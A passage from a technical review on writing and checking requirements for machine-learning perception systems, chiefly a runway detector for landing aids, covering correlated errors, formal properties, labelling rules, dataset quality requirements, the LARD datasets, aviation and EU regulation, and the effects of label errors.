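Now suppose that all misses share one cause, such as a low sun that blinds the detector throughout one approach in a hundred. The detector still misses 1% of images, but the probability that it misses the same five images is 1%, a hundred million times higher.

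Real detectors fall somewhere in between, but even a partly shared cause of misses largely determines the result. If the sun is low on 1% of approaches, and the detector misses 90% of images on those approaches and 0.1% on all others, the overall miss rate is again about 1%. The probability of missing all of five given images from the same approach is about 0.01 × 0.9⁵, or 0.6%.

An approach also contains many chances for a run of five misses, because the last 100 seconds deliver 1,000 images at ten images a second. If misses are independent, a run of five occurs on about one approach in ten million, far below the target of one in 10,000. If they have the single shared cause, it occurs on one approach in a hundred, which is a hundred times the target. A detector that meets the requirement "miss no more than 1% of images" could therefore easily meet the safety target or badly fail it.

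A detector with a lower miss rate per image is not necessarily safer. A detector that misses 0.1% of images misses a tenth as many as one that misses 1%, but if all its misses fall on one approach in 1,000, it still exceeds the target failure rate tenfold. Misses are also more likely to be correlated than independent, because images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene in the same light.

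Developers can avoid the conversion by stating the requirement for a sequence: "The detector shall miss five consecutive images on no more than one approach in 10,000." The test data then have to consist of complete approaches, and an assessor has to count approaches instead of images. Durand and colleagues had 3,488 real test images, but they came from only nine flights. (Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁴ takes far more than that.)

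### Properties written as formulas

A performance requirement tolerates a certain number of errors without ruling out any particular one. A partial specification does the opposite, by ruling out certain answers or combinations of answers altogether. Many have the form

for all inputs x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

where f is the network, P describes the inputs the rule covers and Q is what must hold for the output.

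One common property is that small changes to an image should not change the answer much:

|x − x′| < β ⇒ f(x) ≈ f(x′)

For the runway detector, the rule might be that changing the brightness of every pixel by less than 1% must not move a predicted corner by more than one pixel. A local version of the rule fixes x to one image. An assessor can check this version for each image in a test set, but the check guarantees nothing about images that are not close to a test image.

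The global version covers every pair of similar images, which is too strict for a yes-or-no answer. Thousands of tiny changes can turn a picture of a runway into a picture of a field. A detector that correctly answers "runway" at the start and "no runway" at the end must change its answer between two nearly identical pictures. The global version can work for numerical outputs such as corner positions, which can change gradually.

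Small changes in pixels are also not what usually happens at an airport. When the sun moves a few degrees, thousands of pixels can change a great deal while the scene stays almost the same to a pilot. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose comparing similar scenes instead of similar images. If s and s′ are descriptions of two scenes, and R(s) is the image that a scene produces, the rule becomes

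s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

This is closer to what matters for safety, but checking it requires software that turns descriptions into realistic images. Any unrealistic detail in the images weakens the result.

Other rules can be based on physical limits. An aircraft flying at 40 metres a second moves four metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart, so a calculated position that jumps by a kilometre must be wrong. The limit has to be higher than four metres, though, to allow for measurement errors. With the camera described earlier, a 30-metre runway three nautical miles away is about 11 pixels wide, and an error of one pixel in its width changes the calculated distance by roughly 500 metres. At long range, the rule therefore catches only gross mistakes.

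Rules about order, known as monotonicity requirements, are often easier to justify. For example, a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years can't be lower than the risk within five. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a group drawn from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, using separate models to predict the risk over each period from one to ten years. With neural networks and with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, the predicted risk fell at least once as the period grew longer for over 99% of patients. With two other methods, it did so for about 20%. Some violations were to be expected because the ten models were trained independently, but comparing average accuracy would not have revealed them.

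Giunchiglia and colleagues also describe a collection of driving videos with 243 logical rules about which labels can occur together. For example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once:

not (red and green)

Six models trained on these videos broke at least one rule in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever confidence the researchers required before accepting a label. Some training labels also broke the rules, such as by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. Checking labels against rules like these can therefore reveal faults in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it.

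An assessor can check such rules without knowing the right answer. For example, a five-year risk of 8% and a ten-year risk of 6% can't both be right, whatever the patient's true risk is. Because the rules don't refer to the right answer, answers that obey all of them may still be wrong. As Roth and colleagues point out, a system that always gives the same answer is robust to any manipulation of its inputs. A detector that placed the four corners in the same positions in every image would pass the brightness test perfectly.

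Many useful rules, such as "if there is a stop sign ahead, slow down", also contain words that, like "pedestrian", have no definition in pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes letting a second trained network stand in for the definition, so that the rule becomes "if the second network recognises a stop sign, the driving network must slow down". The researchers suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply these reference networks. Software can then check the rule, but only relative to the second network. If both networks overlook a sign covered in snow, the driving network obeys the rule and drives on. (Methods that prove such properties, or force a network to respect them, are a separate subject.)

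### Human performance as the yardstick

A limit on brightness changes needs a number, and 1% is arbitrary. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human performance, because machine vision usually takes over a task that people used to do. It requires that if a change to an image does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the machine's.

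They measure how much a change degrades an image on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to almost 1, using a formula meant to match human judgements of image quality. In their main experiment, with about 2,000 participants, they altered photographs in eight ways, including adding frost, blurring and changing the brightness. They showed each picture to five people for a fifth of a second and asked whether it contained a car. For each type of change, they looked for the level of degradation at which people began to do significantly worse.

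For frost, people's accuracy held up to a level of 0.84, which gives the requirement

accuracy on frosted images up to level 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images.

A companion requirement compares the machine's answers before and after the change, regardless of whether they are correct. For frost, it applies up to level 0.91. It needs no labels, so developers can check it on any images they have.

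None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were large, with one model's accuracy falling from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes in contrast. In other cases, the test was too imprecise to be informative. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under added noise, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.61 points. Given that uncertainty, it could have passed only by scoring about one point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which was impossible because it already got 99.5% of the clean ones right. More test images would have reduced the uncertainty. Although no model demonstrated compliance, the results don't show that every model fell short of the requirements.

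The requirement is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. It compares averages, so a machine may miss an image that every person recognised as long as it does well enough on others. It is also relative. In a small worked example, Hu and colleagues count a classifier as meeting the accuracy requirement because it classifies a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness. A safety-critical detector would also need an absolute target.

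The thresholds do not apply to other kinds of images. For frost on a set of much smaller pictures, the threshold was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A landing system would therefore need its own experiments, preferably with pilots, who look at a runway for much longer than a fifth of a second. Human performance is a suitable standard for judging whether a runway is visible, but it is less useful for locating corners to within two pixels, which no pilot does during a landing.

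### Rules for the people who label the data

Since the labels are often the only record of the correct answer, developers can specify how people produce them. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, asked 20 people from the automated driving industry and research institutes how labelling is specified today. Teams often revised the labelling rules only after annotators found a gap, which left earlier labels inconsistent with later ones. One unresolved question was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One interviewee also saw a contradiction between keeping guidelines short and covering every case.

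In response, some of the same researchers developed the method described in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025). It uses two documents. The car maker, its supplier and the labelling company first agree on a "negotiation card", which records what the system is for, what classes of object exist, how accurate the labels must be and who may change the rules. They then write rules in a fixed form, each stating what the annotator shall do in a given situation and setting, and within what limits. Each rule includes a reason, a test of whether annotators followed it, and a link to the card.

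The researchers demonstrate the method on an emergency braking system for cities. The card treats any missed road user within 50 metres as a safety failure. It requires the labels to include more than 99% of road users, and to be right more than 95% of the time when they distinguish pedestrians from riders. Three of the rules deal with cases that annotators would otherwise have to decide for themselves:

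| Situation | What the annotator must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is partly hidden | Draw the box around the whole estimated body, down to where the feet would touch the ground | The software that predicts the person's path needs the full body |
| An object appears only as a reflection | Ignore it | Reflections can make the car brake for nothing |
| A person is in a wheelchair | Add the label "wheelchair" | The person counts as a rider but moves more slowly than most riders |

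The card defines a pedestrian as a person on foot, which excludes wheelchair users, as the same wording did in the dictionary. The exclusion does no harm here because the card puts wheelchair users in another class that the car must also detect.

For the runway detector, a rule in this form could specify how to label displaced thresholds: "When the landing threshold is displaced, on any runway in the ODD, the annotator shall mark the near corners at the ends of the threshold line, to within two pixels." The stated reason would be that the position software measures distance to that line. An assessor can have a second person label a sample by the same rule and compare the results. The assessor can also ask the software's developers whether the stated reason is true, which would expose a mistake that all the annotators made in the same way.

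Annotators still have to use judgement when they follow the rules. Two annotators may disagree about where a half-hidden pedestrian's feet are, and the rule for hidden pedestrians does not specify how much of a person must be visible to require a label. Another rule tells annotators to flag images too blurry to classify. If the team then removes those images from the test data, the measured performance will be higher than the real performance, because the camera will still produce blurry images on the road.

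The evidence for DARS is thin so far. Peng and colleagues compared it with a list of 18 types of labelling error, which has 44 underlying causes, and found that it addresses at least one cause of every type. The card addresses 29 of the causes and the individual rules address 18, with some overlap. But this was a comparison on paper, partly by the people who had compiled the list. They acknowledge that the method can't prevent tiredness or unconscious bias, and they have yet to measure whether annotators who use it make fewer mistakes.

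### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

Any written requirement can become a goal in its own right. A team that must avoid five missed images in a row could make the detector report its best guess in every fifth image, however weak the evidence. Runs of five misses would disappear from the test results, but the pilot would sometimes get guidance based on a guess, so the guidance would be worse even though the requirement was meant to make it reliable.

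Roth and colleagues describe this as specification overfitting. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, and training itself adjusts the model to raise the score. If guessing raises the score, the result is likely to be a model that guesses.

Developers can make the problem visible by reporting other measures alongside the one they are trying to improve. In the example, the team would also have to report how often the detector marks a runway where there is none, which would reveal the guesses. Breaking results down by condition, such as low sun, also helps. Of the 74 research papers that Roth and colleagues examined, 42 reported at least two measures of the additional properties, four looked closely at performance on the main task, two did both, and 26 did neither.

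They also recommend that anyone proposing a measure state how it differs from the quality it is meant to capture. For the five-image rule, the proposer could state that it counts missing reports but ignores wrong ones. Another remedy is to keep some measures out of development. The developers might work with blur, frost and noise while the assessor tests with water drops on the lens. This works best the first time, because water drops become another development target once the assessor reports the result and the team adjusts the model to it.

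Regulation can strengthen the incentive. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that complies with an official technical standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, such as robustness. According to Roth and colleagues, the Act is based on two assumptions: that every requirement has a measure that captures it accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy the measure will not make it worse overall. A detector that guesses in every fifth image would violate both.

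## What makes a dataset good enough, and how is that checked?

Labelling rules control how people mark each image, but not which images the dataset contains. Annotators could follow every rule, and the dataset could still have no images taken in low sun. Developers therefore also need data quality requirements (DQRs), which are checkable conditions that a dataset must meet, such as a range of distances to cover or a maximum labelling error.

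### Quality depends on the intended use

ISO/IEC 5259, the international standard on data quality for machine learning, defines quality by whether data meet an organisation's requirements for a specific context. This is often shortened to "fitness for use", according to *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), a paper on collecting data from cars.

Under this definition, a dataset is good or bad only for a particular use. Ten thousand sharp, correctly labelled pictures of runways at noon might be excellent for a daytime landing aid but useless for one that has to work at night. The result also depends heavily on the requirements. If they don't include low sun, a dataset with no low-sun images can still pass.

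The standard separates what the data could offer from what a particular system can use. A very detailed image may show a worn threshold line clearly, but the detail is lost on a network that shrinks every image before processing it. Reis and colleagues point to more than 38 quality characteristics in the literature, with no agreed way of dividing or naming them. Six matter most for the runway detector:

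| Attribute | Meaning | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels and other values match reality | A label is ten pixels away from the true corner |
| Completeness | The data cover all conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), including rare ones | No image shows a shallow approach |
| Representativeness | The mix of conditions matches the mix in operation | Half the images come from an airport with 2% of the landings |
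| Relevance | The data suit the task | Many images show the aircraft taxiing |
| Traceability | Records link each item to its origin and to the requirement it serves | Nobody knows which camera took a picture |
| Independence | Training, validation and test data do not share sources that make the test too easy | Images from one approach are in both the training and test data |

Developers can lose the independence of test data from training data without noticing. Suppose they shuffle all the images from their flights and put 80% into the training set. The camera takes ten images a second, so for about 96% of the test images, the training set contains an image taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. The test then mostly measures how well the detector handles near-copies of its training images.

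Keeping all images from a flight in the same set prevents near-copies from appearing in both training and test data, but two flights to the same airport still show the same runway and surroundings. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two well-known driving datasets whose training and test data often cover the same streets. When researchers separated the sets by location, the measured performance of map-making models dropped significantly. The equivalent for a runway detector is to put all images from an airport in the same set.

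### Representative data contain few dangerous cases

Two of the attributes, representativeness and completeness, conflict. Suppose the sun is low on 1% of approaches and 2% of landings are on runways with a displaced threshold. If the two are unrelated, a perfectly representative set of 10,000 images contains about 100 with low sun and only about two with both. To get 500 images with both, the developers would have to collect 2.5 million. Searching specifically for those 500 is much less work, but the dataset then no longer matches the mix of conditions in operation.

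Car makers have the same problem on a larger scale. Reis and colleagues note that recordings from ordinary driving overwhelmingly show common scenes, and that copying the few rare ones doesn't solve this and can make it worse. They propose that the car select what to record as it drives, based partly on what the dataset still lacks.

An enriched dataset also changes the meaning of a test score. Suppose the runway detector misses 0.1% of images in ordinary light and 30% in low sun. If low sun makes up 1% of the images in operation, the overall miss rate is

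0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 0.4%.

On a test set enriched so that half the images have low sun, the same detector misses about 15%. Both figures are correct, but only the first is the miss rate to expect in operation. Developers can calculate that rate from the enriched set by measuring the miss rate in each condition and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in operation. The enriched set also gives a more reliable estimate of the 30% miss rate in low sun, because it contains many more low-sun images.

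This works only if the weights are right. At an airport where 3% of the images have low sun, the same detector misses about 1% overall. An assessor therefore needs evidence for the frequencies as well as the miss rates.

### Three documents for a railway signal reader

In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), from companies including Safran, Thales, Continental and the French railway SNCF, propose a workflow for specifying and checking a dataset. Their example is a system that reads the light signals beside a railway track, as train drivers do now. A trained model receives a camera image with a box around the signal and estimates the signal's state. Signals keep trains a safe distance apart, and the researchers treat the signalling system as SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level.

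They started from existing standards for navigation databases and railway configuration data, but found that these don't cover data that determine a program's logic. Their workflow adds three documents.

The first is the dataset definition standard, a list of about 50 general recommendations that any project can use. For example, it recommends recording data with equipment as close as possible to that used in operation, and including each class in the same proportion as in operation. Developers may depart from either recommendation if they justify it. Picard and colleagues accept a deliberate bias towards safety as a justification, which allows for enriched data.

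The second document, the dataset requirement specification, applies to one project. Some of its requirements come from the system's requirements and others from the general recommendations. For example, the signal reader has to work day and night, so the data must cover a specified range of light levels or sun elevations (the sun's angle above or below the horizon).

The system's requirements omit most of the conditions that matter. Train drivers know from experience that speed and changes in contrast make signals harder to read, so these go on the list of conditions. But a learned component may also be sensitive to things drivers never notice, such as temperature. Picard and colleagues therefore trace the light's path from the signal to the camera sensor and ask what could change it on the way. For instance, a banked track tilts the signal in the image, and vibration moves the camera.

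This analysis can show that rain affects the image, but not how much it will affect the model's output. The developers may not have chosen a model at that stage. The researchers suggest refining the dataset's specification as the model develops. This is practical, but an assessor then has to track which version of the data met which version of the requirements.

They also require "innocuity", meaning the dataset must not specify anything beyond the intended function unless the developers show the addition is harmless. This requirement is much harder to check than a range of light levels, because nobody can list everything a dataset might specify by accident.

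The third document is the dataset verification plan, with a procedure for checking each requirement. Developers have to write it before they collect the data, because a check may need information that the model itself doesn't use. The published example checks sun elevation:

1. Read the time and GPS position recorded with each image.
2. Calculate the sun's elevation at that time and place.
3. Count the images in each band of elevation.
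4. Compare the counts with the distribution in the specification, and fail the dataset if the error in any band exceeds 10%.

If the team hadn't recorded times and positions, it couldn't run this check at all.

The 10% limit is ambiguous. Suppose the specification calls for 5% of 20,000 images, or 1,000, to have the sun less than ten degrees above the horizon. If the limit is relative, between 900 and 1,100 images are acceptable. If it means ten percentage points, the dataset could pass with no such images. The relative reading is safer, but even then all 1,000 low-sun images could be free of glare, because the check doesn't record whether the sun is in front of the camera or behind it.

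Picard and colleagues prefer automatic checks like this one because software can examine every image and repeat the check whenever the dataset changes. When people must do the checking, the plan must state how to choose the sample, what skills the inspectors need, and how they decide.

The work needs an expert in the application, one in the recording equipment and one in machine learning. The machine learning expert, for example, makes sure that frames from one video don't end up in both the training and test data. Japan AISI's *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) also concludes that no single role or department can manage data quality alone.

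### Turning a landing into requirements on images

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, apply a similar process to a runway detector. They use LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset that some of them had developed. It contains artificial images made with Google Earth Studio and a smaller number of real frames from YouTube landing videos.

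The landing system has three stages, modelled on Daedalean's. A first network draws a box around the runway, a second finds the four corners inside the box, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position. The dataset requirements apply to the first network.

The researchers begin with the aircraft. They define a "landing approach cone", which is the set of all positions and orientations from which the system must work. Six parameters describe it:

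| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the aiming point, measured along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | Steepness of the line from the aircraft down to the aiming point | 2.2° to 3.8° downwards |
| Lateral path angle | Deviation to the left or right of the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Direction of the nose relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
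| Pitch | Angle of the nose above or below the horizon | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Tilt of the wings | −10° to 10° |

At three nautical miles, these angles allow the aircraft to be about 213 to 369 metres high and up to 389 metres to either side of the centreline. The permitted region narrows as the aircraft approaches.

Finding any runway in any such image would still be too broad a task, so the researchers add three restrictions. The runway must have a "piano", the row of painted stripes near its threshold, and it must be entirely in view. Other runways may be visible, but the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of only one, because an object detector can't determine which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use.

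The developers have to take these restrictions back to the engineers responsible for the aircraft, who may need to change the system or the conditions for using it. The last restriction shows why, because the distance range, taken literally, conflicts with the requirement that the whole runway be visible. Cappi and colleagues place the aiming point 300 metres beyond the threshold, so an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point has already passed the threshold, and a forward-facing camera can't see the runway's near corners.

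A fourth restriction came from the image-generation software. Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the researchers limited the ODD to clear daylight. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can produce these conditions, but their quality checks apply to the restricted version. Narrowing an ODD for lack of data is reasonable as long as the aircraft's operators know about the limit and the reason for it.

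At this point, the ODD for the network is still the infinite set of images that a camera could take during a permitted landing. To make it checkable, the researchers convert the landing geometry into positions in the image, using the standard projection

image position = K · [R | t] · X

where X is the position of a point on the runway. The matrix [R | t] converts it to coordinates relative to the camera, and K projects it onto the image, taking account of the focal length.

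Take the camera from the earlier examples, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and mount it so that it points along the aircraft's axis. If the wings are level and the runway is straight ahead, the aiming point appears this far below the centre of the image:

2,000 × tan(a − p)

where a is the angle of the aiming point below the horizon and p is the angle of the nose below the horizon. The cone allows a to range from 2.2° to 3.8° and p from 0° to 8°. The aiming point must therefore appear between 133 pixels below the centre and 203 pixels above it. If it appears elsewhere in a supposedly valid image of this kind, either the image is outside the ODD or its recorded position is wrong. The developers now have a condition that software can check in every image.

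There is no equally simple formula for weather and lighting. Developers may have to translate "mist" into ranges of brightness and contrast, justify those ranges, and account for the difference in weather between Toulouse and Montreal.

Cappi and colleagues also asked what people use to recognise a runway, and sorted the answers by importance. A runway's shape, clear edges and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks can help, but the detector must also work without them. The colour of surrounding fields and the presence of mountains should make no difference, so the dataset needs runways in many kinds of landscape. For things that resemble runways, such as motorways, the researchers list features that should rule out a detection, including cars and a central barrier. These lists depend on distance, because markings may be invisible from several kilometres away.

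### How far LARD met its requirements

Cappi and colleagues derive four DQRs: the source of the data must be suitable, the data must cover the ODD, the distribution of each parameter must match the specified one, and the labels must be accurate. They don't set thresholds for meeting these requirements. For completeness, for example, they ask for guarantees about coverage but don't specify how much is enough. A checkable version might require each half-mile band between 0.5 and 3 nautical miles to contain at least 15% of the test images, and an assessor could then ask why 15% is sufficient.

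The researchers did not establish that the source was suitable. They chose artificial images because labelling enough real ones would have cost too much, and they left the comparison between artificial and real images for future work. Picard and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, had recommended assessing the effect of any difference between the recording equipment and that used in operation. That difference is large for a detector trained on Google Earth pictures.

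The evidence for completeness is better. Plots show that the training positions fill the whole cone and the smaller test set covers a variety of positions. The airports are spread around the world and have different runway surfaces and landscapes. But a plot can't show whether every important combination of conditions is present.

To check representativeness, the researchers assume that the test set represents the ODD and compare the training set with it. The position of the runway in the image and the size of the box around it have similar distributions in both sets, but both sets could differ from real landings in the same way. The real images already suggest one difference, since runways in them tend to be further down and to the right, apparently because of where people had mounted cameras in the cockpit.

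The comparison also covers only one feature at a time. Suppose a tenth of landings take place at dusk and a tenth are on runways with worn paint. If the two conditions are unrelated, one landing in a hundred involves both, but a dataset could contain the right proportion of each condition without any image that shows both.

Cappi and colleagues found that few images contain large runway boxes. This gap could affect the detector when the aircraft is close to the ground and has little time to recover from an error. They recommend investigating it further.

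They consider the accuracy requirement met because software calculates where each corner should appear in an artificial image. This removes the inconsistency between human annotators, but the calculation depends on correct runway coordinates. If a corner is recorded five metres to one side of its true position, the label is wrong by more than five pixels at one nautical mile with the camera described above. That would exceed the two-pixel limit in the earlier example, and every image of that runway would have the same fault.

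### What LARD 2.0 changed

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, started from an open database of the world's runways and found that its coordinates were usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more after a runway had been repainted. Different image sources also placed the same runway at slightly different coordinates.

They corrected the coordinates separately for each source. They generated a top-down picture of each threshold and manually removed unusable pictures. They then labelled the painted stripes in 500 pictures and trained a detector to find them in the rest. Because they knew the camera's position, they could convert the corners of the stripes into ground coordinates. This makes labelling fast and consistent, but the labels depend on another learned component, so an assessor should compare a sample of the labels with surveyed positions.

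LARD 2.0 also changes the ODD. The first version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The new version covers 260 of the 300 busiest airports, leaving out those with poor satellite images. The approach now ends 280 metres before the threshold, which removes the conflict over seeing the near corners.

The new cone, which Bougacha and colleagues describe as tighter, is tighter mainly in sideways deviation, where the limit falls from 4° to 3°. The range of permitted descent angles widens to 1.8° to 5.2°, and pitch now ranges from 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up. The roll limit depends on distance, falling from 30° far from the runway to 10° close to it. An assessor comparing results from the two versions would therefore be comparing performance on different tasks.

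The images come from five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The researchers planned 30 images of each runway from each source, ten in each of three distance segments. This should have produced about 147,000 images, but only about 110,000 remained after quality control. Some virtual cameras had ended up inside a hillside, and some runways had badly distorted markings. Such losses are unlikely to be random, because airports near high ground may lose more images than others. The developers therefore need to check coverage again after removing the failed images.

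Within each segment, the generator draws every position and angle uniformly from the permitted range. This covers the edges of the cone well, but pilots try to stay near its middle, so the dataset is more complete than representative. The software can also use recorded flight paths, so a team could build a separate, more realistic test set. Bougacha and colleagues assigned about half the airports to training and half to testing, so no test runway appears in the training data.

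They also had to decide how to label runways just outside the ODD. They call a runway "Extended ODD" if at least one parameter exceeds its normal range but remains within twice the limit. To measure the effect of this choice, they trained two detectors that differed only in which runways each was told to report. The table gives their average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the runways with fewer false reports. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area covered by the two.

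| Runways labelled for training | Score when only runways inside the ODD count | Score when extended runways also count |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD only | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| Inside the ODD and extended | 0.870 | 0.967 |

Each detector did better under the rule it was trained on. The second found 7,808 of the 8,178 extended runways, while the first found 4,632. Whether that is an improvement depends on the system's requirements. Early detection might help an aircraft returning to the approach path, but at an airport with parallel runways, reporting the neighbouring runway could be dangerous.

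Bougacha and colleagues propose a third score that, given the detector's output, counts whichever extended runways produce the best result. The two detectors score almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.969. The score is useful for comparing models near the boundary, but it is weak safety evidence because it doesn't penalise a detector for missing an extended runway or for reporting one.

A second experiment helps show whether the image sources are suitable. The researchers trained 11 detectors on different combinations of the five sources. The one trained on all five had the best overall score, while the one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Doing well on one simulator's images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on images from other sources. All five sources are artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these detectors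 would work with a real camera. The dataset is also limited to clear daylight.

### What rules and standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, a published specification on AI safety in road vehicles, treats a dataset as a product with its own development process, according to Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm. Developers write requirements for the dataset, design and build it, verify it against the requirements, validate it for its intended use and then maintain it. The properties to consider include accuracy, completeness, representativeness, traceability and independence, as well as whether the data are current and whether others can verify them.

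The specification also recommends a safety analysis of the dataset. Engineers can reuse prompts from hazard analysis, such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the runway detector, "no" might reveal that the dataset has no images of wet runways, and "wrong" might reveal labels that mark the wrong threshold.

According to Reis and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 lists three reasons why a dataset may be unsuitable: age, reuse and bias. A dataset may be too old, for example, if its street scenes were recorded before electric scooters became common. Reuse causes problems when the original camera differs from the new one, and the same problem affects a landing system developed with satellite pictures.

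Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of requirements with clear pass marks, which are useful only if the requirements themselves are right. One requires at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated, so a dataset with 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels. This is easy to check, but 10,000 nearly identical annotated images would pass. Another allows labelled pedestrians only if no more than 70% of the body is hidden. This excludes someone who is 80% hidden behind a parked van, possibly one of the cases that matter most.

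A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been preparing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for certifying aviation systems that use machine learning. Cappi and colleagues described it in 2024 as unpublished but due soon, so their account may differ from the final text. Under the standard, developers have to describe the ODD with parameters people can understand, each with a range and, where applicable, a distribution. They also have to consider rare and unexpected inputs, and show that the data meet the DQRs.

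The draft also requires traceability in both directions between the ODD and the data. Tracing from the ODD to the images reveals conditions that no image covers, and tracing back reveals data that don't belong, such as a night landing in a daytime dataset. For less critical applications, developers must demonstrate the quality of at least the test data.

EASA is also writing rules, and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, it released a draft third issue of its concept paper for ten weeks of comment. Unlike the second issue, the draft covers more advanced automation and techniques such as reinforcement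 learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The conference paper suggests questions for authorities to ask developers, including how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, whether the data are representative, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. These are the right topics, but the paper sets no numerical limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines prescribe methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

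EASA commissioned research on suitable methods, *MLEAP*, which Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues completed in May 2024. They reviewed more than 80 sources and tested tools for measuring completeness and representativeness. Most of the tools had not been designed to measure either property directly, and none was sufficient alone. They gave useful information about tables and images, but not about speech. The researchers recommend using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is still missing. Experts have to interpret the results, so two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same dataset.

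Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect people's health and safety. EASA's slides on the proposed Act list this duty alongside the agency's own objectives. The Act doesn't specify how representative the data must be, so technical standards or sector rules have to.

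These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For aircraft, the requirements take effect through aviation law. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10, so developers of a runway detector will have to follow whatever data rules result from that proposal.

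## How do training data shape what the system does?

Rules on dataset quality are useful only if better data lead to a safer system. Data affect the system partly through training, which adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error over the training examples. A wrong label means that error is measured against the wrong answer, a duplicate makes one example count twice, and a condition missing from the data is left out of the average.

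These mechanisms are easier to describe than to measure. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) classifies labelling errors in car perception by type, cause and effect, but states that their systematic impact on performance "remains insufficiently understood". The best evidence comes from experiments that degrade one property of the data, retrain the model and measure the change in performance.

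### Wrong labels

The effect of label errors depends largely on whether they cancel out. Suppose annotators place a runway corner at its true position y plus an error e, and training minimises the squared distance between the network's answer and the label. The answer with the lowest average error is then

y + (average of e).

A network with enough examples can learn the correct position of a corner if annotators' errors scatter evenly around it, because those errors average close to zero. But if every annotator places the corner five pixels too far left, the network learns to do the same, and adding more images does not correct it. Detecting this consistent error requires comparison with an independent reference, such as surveyed positions.

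Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, tested the effect of label errors in driving. Their model draws lane lines, road edges and crossings from a car's camera images. Developers can get cheap labels for this task from an existing map, but if the car's estimated position is wrong, the labels end up in the wrong place. The researchers deliberately distorted the training labels in different ways, trained a separate model on each version, and tested every model against correct labels from other locations. Higher scores are better, and 100 is perfect:

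| Errors in the car's estimated position and heading | Share of labels affected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.8 |
| Heading wrong by up to 0.5°, position correct | 100% | 45.7 |
| Position drifts by up to 2 m, with heading errors | 50% | 43.1 |
| Position drifts by up to 2 m, with heading errors | 100% | 38.9 |
| Position weaves by up to 1 m, heading follows the false path | 100% | 37.8 |
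| Position weaves by up to 2 m, heading follows the false path | 100% | 27.0 |

The smallest label errors made no measurable difference. Distorting all the labels instead of half more than doubled the loss, from 2.7 points to 6.9, so the correct labels seem to have reduced the effect of the wrong ones. The models' position errors also grew less than the label errors, as expected if some of the label errors cancelled out.

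Two of the datasets had the same two-metre limit on position error but led to scores of 38.9 and 27.0. Blumberg and colleagues attribute most of the damage to heading errors, whose effect grows with distance. A one-degree error shifts an object at 30 metres by about half a metre. A data quality requirement (DQR) that limited only position error would therefore accept both datasets.

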